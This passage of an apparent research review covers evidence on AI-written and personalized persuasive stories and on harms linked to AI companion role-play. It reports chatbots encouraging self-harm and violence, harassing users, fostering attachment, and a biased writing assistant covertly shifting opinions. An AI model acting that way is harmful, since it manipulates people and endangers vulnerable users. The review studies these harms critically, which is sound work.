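That number needs to be compared with how many deaths to expect without the game. At the time, about 12 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 24 killed themselves each year. If only a million people of that age played, about 120 would have died by suicide every year even if the game had no effect. A list of 28 deaths over several years therefore doesn't show whether players were at higher risk.

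The few researchers who examined players found nothing unusual. In 1998, Robert Carter and David Lester reported that a small group of male players were no more depressed or suicidal than other male students. Such a study could easily miss a danger to a few vulnerable players, and lonely or unhappy teenagers may be more likely than others to take up the game. Nobody seems to have compared suicide rates among similar teenagers who did and did not play, which would be necessary to settle the question.

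## Do AI-written and personalized stories persuade more?

AI-written stories seem to persuade readers about as well as human-written ones, though few experiments have compared the two. Tailoring a message to one person makes it little more persuasive, but researchers have tested this mostly with political arguments, not stories. The most promising result comes from the As-If Machine, a system that helps people write a story about their own lives. In two experiments it made distant risks feel closer, but it clearly changed opinions in only one, and neither measured behavior.

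### Stories by ChatGPT and by people

Chu and Liu (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Can AI tell good stories?* In three preregistered experiments, they compared human-written stories from social science research and campaigns with versions ChatGPT wrote using GPT-4. Readers were equally absorbed in both versions in two of the experiments and less absorbed in ChatGPT's version in the other. ChatGPT's stories were often as persuasive as the originals.

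Readers also tended to raise fewer objections to ChatGPT's stories, perhaps because the model writes fluently and logically. If stories persuade by keeping readers from objecting, ChatGPT's versions should have been more persuasive than the originals, but on the whole they weren't. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because ChatGPT's stories may have had a weakness that canceled out the advantage. Chu and Liu suggest that the model's lack of lived experience and creativity may limit its storytelling.

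The human-written stories came from research and campaigns, so the results don't show that GPT-4 could match a good novelist. They are also weak evidence about today's models, which are much stronger.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons of how persuasive people and the kind of AI that runs chatbots are. The average difference was 0.02 SD, which is practically nothing. But only two of the comparisons used stories. Both came from Chu and Liu, and together they had 734 of the 17,422 participants, about 4 percent. Most of the others tested political or health messages. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, and in some cases one side did clearly better.

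Newer AI models are more persuasive than people in arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policies in text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had chosen and researched the topics in advance.

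The AI systems won mainly by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages written at human speed, it did no better than the debaters. By then, the debaters had spent about eight hours using a coaching tool to review their earlier conversations and practice against the AI. Writing five times as many words lets a debater include more facts, but it is unclear whether it would help a storyteller.

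The voice also affects how persuasive a spoken story is. In *AI vs. Human Voices* (Dai, Lee and Kim, 2024), 228 people listened to a message that corrected myths about COVID-19 vaccines. The human voice was more persuasive than the AI voice, especially when the message was a story. AI voices have improved since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

### Do readers mind an AI author?

Chu and Liu's experiments found that readers like a story less when they think an AI wrote it, whoever actually did, according to the University of Florida article *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*. A newer experiment, reported in Todasco and Cesare's *Know Your Author* (2026), found no clear penalty. Each American reader got one of two 200-word stories, both written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Some readers saw an invented human author's name, some saw Claude's name, and some saw no author.

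On a seven-point scale that combined enjoyment, creativity and similar ratings, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. The gap between the first two is about 0.14 standard deviations. With only 254 readers in the analysis, the data are consistent with anything from a small advantage for the AI label to a penalty of almost half a standard deviation. Stories with no author line scored lowest, which suggests that much of the variation was chance.

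Readers typically guessed that the story took 148 minutes to write when the label credited a human author, and 6 minutes when it credited Claude. Readers who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, even among those who saw Claude's name. Todasco and Cesare think people use effort as a sign of quality, but readers who enjoyed the story may have assumed that it took longer to write.

Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while readers who liked AI showed little or no such preference. The researchers excluded 43 of the original 300 participants because they could not correctly say afterward whose name they had seen. Outside an experiment, many readers will overlook a label, so its average effect is probably even smaller.

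In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans received an AI-generated message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds.

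Those messages were arguments, which readers can judge without caring who made them. Personal writing may be different. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that readers often saw AI authorship as breaking social expectations in emotional or personal contexts. Of the 103 complaints that the writer had made too little effort, 77 came from people who learned that AI had produced at least half the text.

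Readers may be more forgiving when they can see why someone used AI. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a school district with about 50,000 students that had collected thousands of comments as it redrew its attendance zones. The researchers used AI to combine 2,480 of the comments into 124 first-person stories, which people then checked. Residents broadly accepted this use of AI because there was so much feedback to summarize, but some participants in a separate experiment criticized it.

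That experiment compared stories built mostly from experiences with stories built mostly from opinions. The experience-based stories produced more respect and trust between people who disagreed, but did not change anyone's position on diversity in education. AI wrote both kinds, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI writes them better than people do.

### Fitting the message to one person

The largest test of personalization is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with AI models that tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. Participants again rated their agreement on a 100-point scale.

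The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that came with details such as age, gender and party. They also used a second model, trained on the same details, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95 percent interval: 0.22 to 0.64), much less than other changes did, and no method added more than 1 point.

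| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (models with downloadable weights) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Having a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

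The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the researchers attribute the 3.5 points to post-training, the training a company gives a model after it has learned to predict text. Some of the gain from conversation may come from the extra material, since the single message was 200 words long and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. About 40 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

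The 0.43 points also leave out personalization that happened during the conversation. Every model, including those that started with no information about the participant, could respond to what the participant wrote. The experiments therefore measured what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. A profile could matter more for a finished story, which can't otherwise adapt to the reader.

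Storytelling was one of eight strategies that the researchers told the models to use. Facts and evidence worked best, at 2.3 points better than a plain instruction to be persuasive. The second-best strategy beat the plain instruction by only 1.4 points, so storytelling gained at most that much. But an anecdote in a political discussion is very different from a soap opera. The newer GPT-4o was also less accurate when told to use facts and evidence, with 62 percent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies.

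Studies of personalization have had mixed results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites some in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values did better than generic ones, and large studies that found little benefit.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with mixed results on personalization. Americans read six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity, and could give away some or all of a 10-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 or a person had written each post for a general audience, for people like the participant, or for people unlike the participant. Posts for people unlike the participant raised less in the first experiment, with 658 people, and posts for people like the participant raised more in the second, with 642. AI posts raised slightly more than human ones in both.

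These posts used only four facts about the reader: age group, sex, political side and whether they were religious. That makes them closer to advertisements aimed at a group, such as older conservative women, than to messages written for one person. The posts also didn't put the reader into a story. If personalization makes a story more persuasive, it may be because readers see what would happen to them. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

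### How the As-If Machine works

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to increase psychological closeness, or how near an event or risk feels to one's own life. For example, a reader may accept that a satellite attack is possible and still feel that it has nothing to do with them.

Suppose a woman with a heart condition takes part in the experiment on science funding. She first fills in a form about her health concern, her usual Friday afternoon and how she deals with stress. The system turns her answers into a short profile, then works in four steps, each with its own instructions to an AI model.

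The first step is to write an opening in which she calls to see a cardiologist and learns that the earliest appointment is 14 months away, because the hospital has lost a federal grant for training specialists. The second is to predict how the delay would affect her in particular. Perhaps she gets too tired to climb her stairs. The third is to combine the opening and the predictions into a plot, which she never sees.

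She then continues the story from the opening for about six minutes. Whenever she pauses mid-sentence, the fourth step suggests the next few words, based on the hidden plot and what she has written so far. She can press Tab to accept the suggestion or keep typing to ignore it.

Early testers objected to AI text that stated what they felt, so the researchers restricted the system to events and physical details and left the emotions to participants. In the satellite stories, the AI's typical words included "street" and "kitchen," while the participants' included "worried" and "panic." Participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, about one in six, so they wrote much of the text themselves.

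### Two experiments on distant risks

The first experiment, in April 2026, randomly assigned 1,007 American adults to one of three groups. One group used the As-If Machine to write about the delayed appointment. The second read a story from earlier research about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new immune therapy. The third used the same system to write an unrelated story about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colors.

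The second experiment, in August, had 894 participants and the same three groups, but the topic was an attack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. The comparison story was a scenario from a NATO workshop. The table shows how much higher, in standard deviations, the As-If Machine group scored than the other two.

| Outcome | Compared with the expert-written story | Compared with unrelated co-writing |
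|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be zero) |
| Attitudes, satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effects on attitudes to satellite security were large. On a 100-point scale, people who had written about an attack rated the personal importance of satellite security at 83, compared with 72 for those who read the NATO scenario and 69 for those who wrote about something else. When asked whether they would vote against a candidate who cut its funding, the three groups averaged 72, 62 and 58, respectively. The voting answers were intentions, reported within minutes of writing the story, and nobody checked how anyone voted.

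The As-If Machine did better than two expert-written stories that had little persuasive effect themselves. Subtracting one column from the other shows that the cancer story left attitudes 0.06 SD lower than unrelated writing did, and the NATO scenario left them 0.12 SD higher. Chance could explain either difference. A good drama might have been harder for the As-If Machine to outperform.

The texts also differed in content. The cancer story was about a scientific success, while the participants' own stories were about what happens when funding disappears. One of the two closeness questions asked whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them. The first group had just spent six minutes imagining this, so they would be expected to score higher. The NATO scenario is a fairer comparison because it also described the everyday consequences of an attack. The advantage in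 closeness was about the same there, which makes the result more convincing.

### Why opinions moved on one topic only

Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had settled opinions about science funding. Over two years, 493 American news stories in a large archive mentioned it, compared with 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in people's views on science funding than on space cybersecurity, though still only about 4 percent.

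Participants who knew little about a topic generally changed more. Among those least familiar with science funding, the As-If Machine raised support by 0.32 SD compared with the cancer story and 0.21 SD compared with unrelated writing. Among everyone else, the effect was zero. For satellite security, the effect compared with unrelated writing was clearly larger among the less familiar (0.84 SD) than among the rest (0.53 SD). Compared with the other story, the effects were 0.68 and 0.47 SD, which did not clearly differ. The Brazilian soap operas similarly had their largest effects on women with the least schooling.

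Another explanation is that the second experiment used better questions. The first measured attitudes with only two questions, one of which was what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. The average answer was between 17 and 19 percent, while the real share is under 1 percent. Such answers are too noisy to reveal a small change in attitude. The second experiment used seven questions about importance, spending and voting. The researchers tested several other explanations, such as changes to the software, and found little support for them, but they cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the questions.

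Some participants did not believe their own stories. In the first experiment, people complained that a 14-month wait was unrealistic. In the second, one called the scenario "a bit too doomsday to be believable." The system could also get personal details wrong, as when it suggested a call to an aunt who had died. Some people became so occupied with their own medical problem that they stopped thinking about science funding as a policy.

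### Closeness or absorption?

Closeness seems to explain these effects better than absorption, which most theories of narrative persuasion would credit. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined both experiments and used mediation analysis to compare the As-If Machine with the expert-written stories. They estimated an effect on attitudes of 0.15 SD through closeness alone, 0.05 SD through closeness that then increased absorption, and zero through absorption alone.

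This result needs caution because the researchers measured closeness, absorption and attitudes at the same time and randomly assigned none of them, which can make the estimates misleading. In the science experiment's comparison with unrelated writing, they attribute a gain of 0.33 SD to closeness, but the whole effect was only 0.10 SD. Both numbers can be right only if writing the story also *reduced* support for science funding by 0.23 SD in some other way. More likely, people who already value science find its funding more relevant to their lives, which would inflate the estimate for closeness. Earlier experiments that tried to make distant problems feel closer have had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behavior.

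It is also unclear which part of the As-If Machine produces its effect, because participants got a personalized story, an alarming scenario and a writing task all at once. Those who accepted more of the AI's suggestions did not change more, and those who felt more in control of the story did not end up with more favorable attitudes. These findings are only correlational, but the second fits experiments on interactive fiction without AI, in which making choices gave readers a sense of control but rarely had much other effect.

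A later study could add a group that reads finished stories about their own lives, to test whether doing the writing matters, and a group that writes with the same system about a stranger, to test whether personalization matters. It should also question people again after a few months.

### When the suggestions are biased

The same system could make an invented risk feel real. Whoever runs it chooses the scenario and how forceful the suggestions are. Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants the general scenario in advance, but someone else could withhold that information.

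In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, participants wrote short opinion pieces about whether social media is good for society. They did not know that their AI writing assistant favored one answer, and their own opinions shifted toward that answer. This influence did not depend on a story.

Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that their system is probably less risky than text that people only read, since participants write the story and can reject every suggestion. They may underestimate the risk, because in a 1954 experiment by Janis and King, students who gave a talk were often more persuaded by it than those who listened. Someone who accepts a biased suggestion may later remember the thought as their own.

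In ordinary AI fiction, there may be no persuader. Gupta and colleagues describe a "solipsistic reader-writer," who asks for a story and then reads it with no other person involved. In the As-If Machine, by contrast, researchers chose the message, so its results apply best to cases where a campaign, a company or a government chooses the message.

### From opinions to actions

AI conversations can change what people do, at least when the action is easy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a real petition, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. In the first experiment, the people it tried to persuade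 were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue increased support for the petition the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of all the techniques. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

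The researchers found no correlation between an approach's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. But they compared only 15 approaches in one experiment and eight in the other, and all eight raised signing by similar amounts, so they could easily have missed a real one. Still, *Sensed but Not Told* reports a similar result in studies of charity chatbots, where changing the bot's emotional language or personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

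The strongest result on behavior comes from the experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. The canvassers had to work by text, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

All of these participants were paid, and few people would spend seven minutes discussing a petition with a chatbot on their own time. A story might hold their attention longer, but the second petition experiment did not include storytelling among its techniques. The As-If Machine could fill this gap at little extra cost by giving its next participants the chance to sign a real petition after they finish their stories.

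## What has happened to people who role-play with AI characters?

Most people who role-play with AI characters seem to know the characters are made up. Experiments with AI companions have found short-term relief from loneliness but no clear lasting effect on people's social lives. But a few users have killed themselves or planned violence after long exchanges with a character. Several families sued Character.AI, where users create and talk with chatbot characters. The company settled, so no court has decided whether its characters caused a death.

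### Make-believe with a prop that answers

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) argues that most people who fall in love with a chatbot are doing what readers of novels do, though they may look deceived because the program probably has no feelings to return. The paper relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared fiction to children's games of make-believe. When children playing doctor use a cup as a stethoscope, the cup is a prop, an object that helps settle what is true in the game. A novel is also a prop. Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* makes it true in the story that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy, and a reader can pity him without believing he ever lived.

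With a chatbot, the prop is the text on the screen, which changes in response to the player. One of the paper's examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend, Leo. She chose his personality and told him about her own life and fantasies, and the chatbot then gave Leo two other lovers. Ayrin didn't believe Leo was real, but she said his effects on her life were. Another woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels.

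These quotations come from a few press interviews and one study of chatbots that imitate the dead, and people who have lost track of the fiction may be less likely to describe it that way. Still, the account explains how a character can deeply affect someone who knows it is invented. The account also fits Green and Brock's finding that labeling a story as fiction made little difference to what readers believed afterward.

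Voinea and colleagues compare chatbots with novels and video games in four ways:

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete before publication, almost none afterward | Sets the rules and can update them | Sets limits and can change them, but doesn't script the replies |
| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with each message |
| User's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within the rules | Helps write the story |
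| Time | Separate sessions and an ending | Usually separate sessions | Available all day, with no set ending |

Chatbots are less unusual than the table suggests, since people who play *Dungeons & Dragons* also invent a changing story together, sometimes for years. But they play with other people, who can call a break or notice that someone is in trouble. A person alone with a chatbot has no such safeguard unless the company builds one into the software.

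### A weaker border with real life

A chatbot's messages appear in a window that looks just like a conversation with a friend, without the cover and chapters of a book or the loading screens of a game. The character may remember last week's conversation, flatter the user and comment on their actual day. If it writes that it missed the user yesterday, the user may feel obliged to come back. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and presume that companies design it this way to keep people using the product.

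This is plausible, but the paper is philosophical and doesn't test it. Researchers could assign people to the same role-play, presented either in a messaging window or as a play script, and then compare how attached they become and whether they follow the character's advice.

The opposing view is that people who become attached to chatbots are deluded about what they are talking to. In Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes a version of this claim about children. It alleges that the product exploits their inability to tell real friends from artificial ones, and quotes the company's statement that its characters "are good at pretending to be real."

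Both views could be right about different people. Voinea and colleagues accept that children, teenagers and people who are insecure in their relationships may be more likely to confuse the fiction with reality. The distinction matters for safety because Character.AI's notice that everything its characters say is made up can help only people who are confused. If make-believe itself moves people, the notice will do little for users who already know that the characters' words are made up.

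### Mafia bosses and fantasy worlds

The best evidence on what people want from these characters comes from Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. They collected the public descriptions of about 5.8 million Character.AI chatbots created by 337,863 users. They analyzed the 1,468 most popular chatbots in English and 1,000 chosen at random, along with 2,078 posts from Reddit forums.

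About 63 percent of the popular chatbots were romantic or intimate. Many played young men with power over the user's character, such as a boss with the user as his assistant, and a substantial number of the intimate descriptions involved violence or unequal power. The researchers note the similarity to romance novels. Other users wanted to explore a fantasy world. The researchers conclude that romance plots and storytelling describe the platform better than the usual picture of lonely people looking for a companion.

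Studying the popular chatbots separately was sensible because use is extremely uneven. The typical popular chatbot had exchanged about 29 million messages with users, compared with about 800 for the typical randomly chosen one. But a chatbot's description shows only what its creator wanted. The researchers did not see the conversations, which may have been different. For example, a user may have spent weeks telling a mafia boss character about problems at school.

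In the Reddit posts, users disagreed about what they wanted. Some complained that characters turned sexual or violent without being asked, while many others complained that the characters were not sexual or violent enough. Some described themselves as addicted. People who post about a product are often unusually happy or unhappy with it, so the posts cannot show how common these experiences are.

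In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Renwen Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 35,390 excerpts from conversations between 10,149 users and Replika, an app that gives each user a single customizable companion. They sorted Replika's harmful behavior into six categories, including verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. The most common category was harassment and violence, which included unwanted sexual advances.

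The study also separates cases where the chatbot started the harmful behavior from cases where it went along with a user who had. That difference matters in role-play, where a threat from a villain may be what the user requested. However, users chose to post these excerpts on Reddit, and people are more likely to share a shocking exchange than a dull one. The study therefore shows that Replika behaved badly many times, but not how often it did so in ordinary use.

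### Trials of AI companions

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after a short chat with an AI companion. The improvement was about as large as after chatting with another person and larger than after watching YouTube videos. The study measured loneliness immediately afterward, so the improvement may be similar to the lift people get from a good television episode.

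Longer trials have been less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to talk with a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day or to play word games. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it rules out a large average effect but not a small one.

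Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, report a much larger set of trials, with 3,532 participants, that varied how strongly an AI model tried to form a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less but became more attached to them and more interested in having AI companions in the future. A month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. The relationship-seeking models also made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, which is some evidence that a chatbot's design can make users separate fiction from real life less clearly.

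Studies often find that the heaviest users are the loneliest, but this is weak evidence of harm. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation, but not to different amounts of use. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and socialized less with others, but lonely people may have had more time and more reason to chat. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

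*The Rise of AI Companions* surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and found that those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively, confided in it a great deal and had little support from other people. The survey can't show whether the chatbots caused this, but the pattern could still help identify who needs attention.

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yunhao Yuan and colleagues compared the Reddit posts of people who had started using AI companions with those of people who had not but whose earlier posts were similar. After starting, users expressed more emotion and wrote more about other people, but they also used more language associated with loneliness and suicidal thoughts. This matching gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing users with everyone else, but it cannot rule out that a breakup or bereavement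 led someone both to try a companion and to write sadder posts.

None of these trials tested the most popular kind of role-play. Participants mostly chatted as themselves with an assistant or a friendly companion for a few weeks. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to months of role-played romance with a mafia boss character, or checked whether it changes what they accept from a real partner. We also can't learn much about rare events such as suicide from the average results.

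### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after role-playing with Character.AI chatbots, including one that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October, alleging that the app caused his death. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) said that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son in the last months of his life. Neither claim went to trial.

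The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued in its motion that courts had consistently thrown out suits blaming media for speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The suits over *Dungeons & Dragons* had failed too.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim but allowed most of the others to proceed. In such a ruling, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would justify a lawsuit. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage," but she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output.

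She also allowed the app to count as a product, but only for claims about defects, such as a lack of age checks and reporting tools, and not for claims about ideas expressed in it. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, summarizes the ruling from the court record. In later cases, a judge who accepts this distinction might hold a company responsible for letting a child use the app or ignoring a warning sign, but not for the plot of a tragic romance.

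The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's side, called the decision historic. The free-speech group FIRE complained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge's analysis was cursory. A higher court might have settled the question, but the case ended first.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others over injuries to young users, including the suicides of two teenagers (Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice on October 15, so she cannot bring the same claims again. The settlement terms are not in the public docket. Moen reports that three other family suits against the company also ended in October, and that as of October 25 no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. We can't infer from the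 settlement who would have won, because companies sometimes settle cases they would probably win to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and families sometimes settle to avoid years in court even when their case is strong.

### The Windsor Castle intruder

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a Replika character named Sarai about his plan, and it had encouraged him. Voinea and colleagues cite the case as an example of harm linked to chatbots.

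Unlike the American suits, Chail's case ended in a conviction. He pleaded guilty to charges that included an offense under the Treason Act, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The court was judging Chail, not Replika, so the sentence doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the attack.

The timing suggests that Chail's Replika chatbot, Sarai, did not give him the idea. He signed up only weeks before he went to Windsor. Earlier that year he had applied to join the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, which prosecutors said was an attempt to get close to the royal family. Sarai's approval may still have made him more determined. A friend who heard the same plan might have argued with him or called the police.

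The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, and Chail had come to believe that Sarai was an angel, so make-believe is also a poor description of his state of mind. He also presented himself as a *Star Wars* villain, so the chatbot was not the only fiction involved. His case shows that a chatbot can go along with a delusion, but it is weak evidence about the millions of users who are not psychotic.

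### Kentucky's suit and the limits on minors

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case by a state. The complaint alleges that the product encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation, and exposes children to sexual content. It quotes one founder, Noam Shazeer, comparing the work to chemistry in the days of alchemy, when people tried things to see what would happen.

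Kentucky had blacked out many of its examples, but it filed a full version in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that these examples date from 2025 and that some allegedly involved children. The circumstances of the chats are unclear. Answering a distressed child cruelly is a serious failure, but the same words could mean something else in a scene that an adult had deliberately set up. The whole conversation and the user's age would help distinguish these cases.

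Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behavior after the company added safety measures. That is mildly reassuring, but a reporter's few tests can easily miss something that happens once in 10,000 conversations. There seems to be no published ruling on Kentucky's claims.

Character.AI had already announced that in November 2025 it would stop offering open-ended chat to users under 18. Minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they choose a scenario for AI characters to act out. This is closer to a gamebook than to free role-play. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Stories still shows explicit relationships and violence, and that children can get back into open-ended chat by entering a false birth date.

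### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company had more than $50 million in debt and also blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits may have contributed, but neither a bankruptcy nor a settlement is a finding of harm.

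The sale could affect users' safety and privacy. Forty attorneys general warned the court that the limits on minors were voluntary and a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In November, 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said the company held chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

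On December 2, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new firm backed by the investment company Octave Advisors, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the accounts of users under 18 will not go to the buyer. The court still has to approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

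### What the cases cannot show

The deaths linked to chatbots raise the same problem as those blamed on *Dungeons & Dragons*, because nobody seems to have compared suicide rates among users with those among similar people who don't role-play. The known cases include only people who used a chatbot and came to harm, which leaves out users who were unharmed, users who were helped, and people who died by suicide without using one.

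In 2017, about 5 in every 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide. If a quarter of Character.AI's 2.1 million accounts for minors belonged to separate, active users with average risk, about 25 of those users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbots had no effect. So finding several suicides among them would not show that the platform is dangerous.

The national death total would not show that role-play is safe either, because a large increase in risk among users could go unnoticed. The total for this age group was about 1,500. If role-play doubled the risk for those users and caused another 25 deaths a year, the total would rise by less than 2 percent, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

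Chat logs make these cases more informative than the old stories about readers of *Werther*, because they show what the character wrote and when, and whether the user mentioned suicide first. A log can prove that a chatbot failed to respond properly to someone in danger, but it can't show what that person would have done without the chatbot.

Reports of benefits have the same weakness. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and reported in 2024 that 30 of them said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. This is worth taking seriously, but some of them would have survived anyway, and students who had died or stopped using the app could not answer.

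Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the app use of teenagers who went to a hospital after harming themselves with that of teenagers of the same age and mental health history who did not. They could also check whether emergency visits fell among 17-year-olds, compared with 18-year-olds, after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. Few teenagers in either age group would have been heavy users, and some 17-year-olds would have lied about their age, so this comparison would reveal only a large effect. The company's records would be far more useful, if a court or a new owner let researchers link them to health data with proper privacy protections.

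### Should the company be responsible?

Voinea and colleagues argue that people are responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Goethe could not see who was reading *Werther* or change copies already sold. Game companies can monitor players and update the rules, and an AI company can monitor individual conversations and change what its characters say. An AI company can also know that some users will be in danger, even if it can't predict which ones. Making the fiction look like a real conversation adds to the company's responsibility, because confusion is then foreseeable.

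The strongest evidence for this argument may be a small incident in Kieserman and colleagues' study. They found a chatbot whose creator had described it as a pedophile. They reported it to Character.AI, and it was still on the platform several months later. The company didn't write that description, but it knew about the character and could have removed it.

Others regard the lawsuits as "a moral panic based on shaky evidence," a *New York Times* phrase that Voinea and colleagues quote. These critics think people are blaming a new medium for the problems of unhappy teenagers, as they did with *Dungeons & Dragons*. They are right that the cases don't show that role-play increases suicide. Voinea and colleagues overstate how well established the deaths after *Werther* are. They also explain who is responsible if a chatbot causes harm, but don't show how often that happens.

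But a company can have a duty to act before anyone has measured the average effect. Nobody needs a trial to know that a character should not encourage suicide when a user says they want to die. The charge of moral panic is much stronger against banning role-play altogether than against requiring companies to handle such moments properly.

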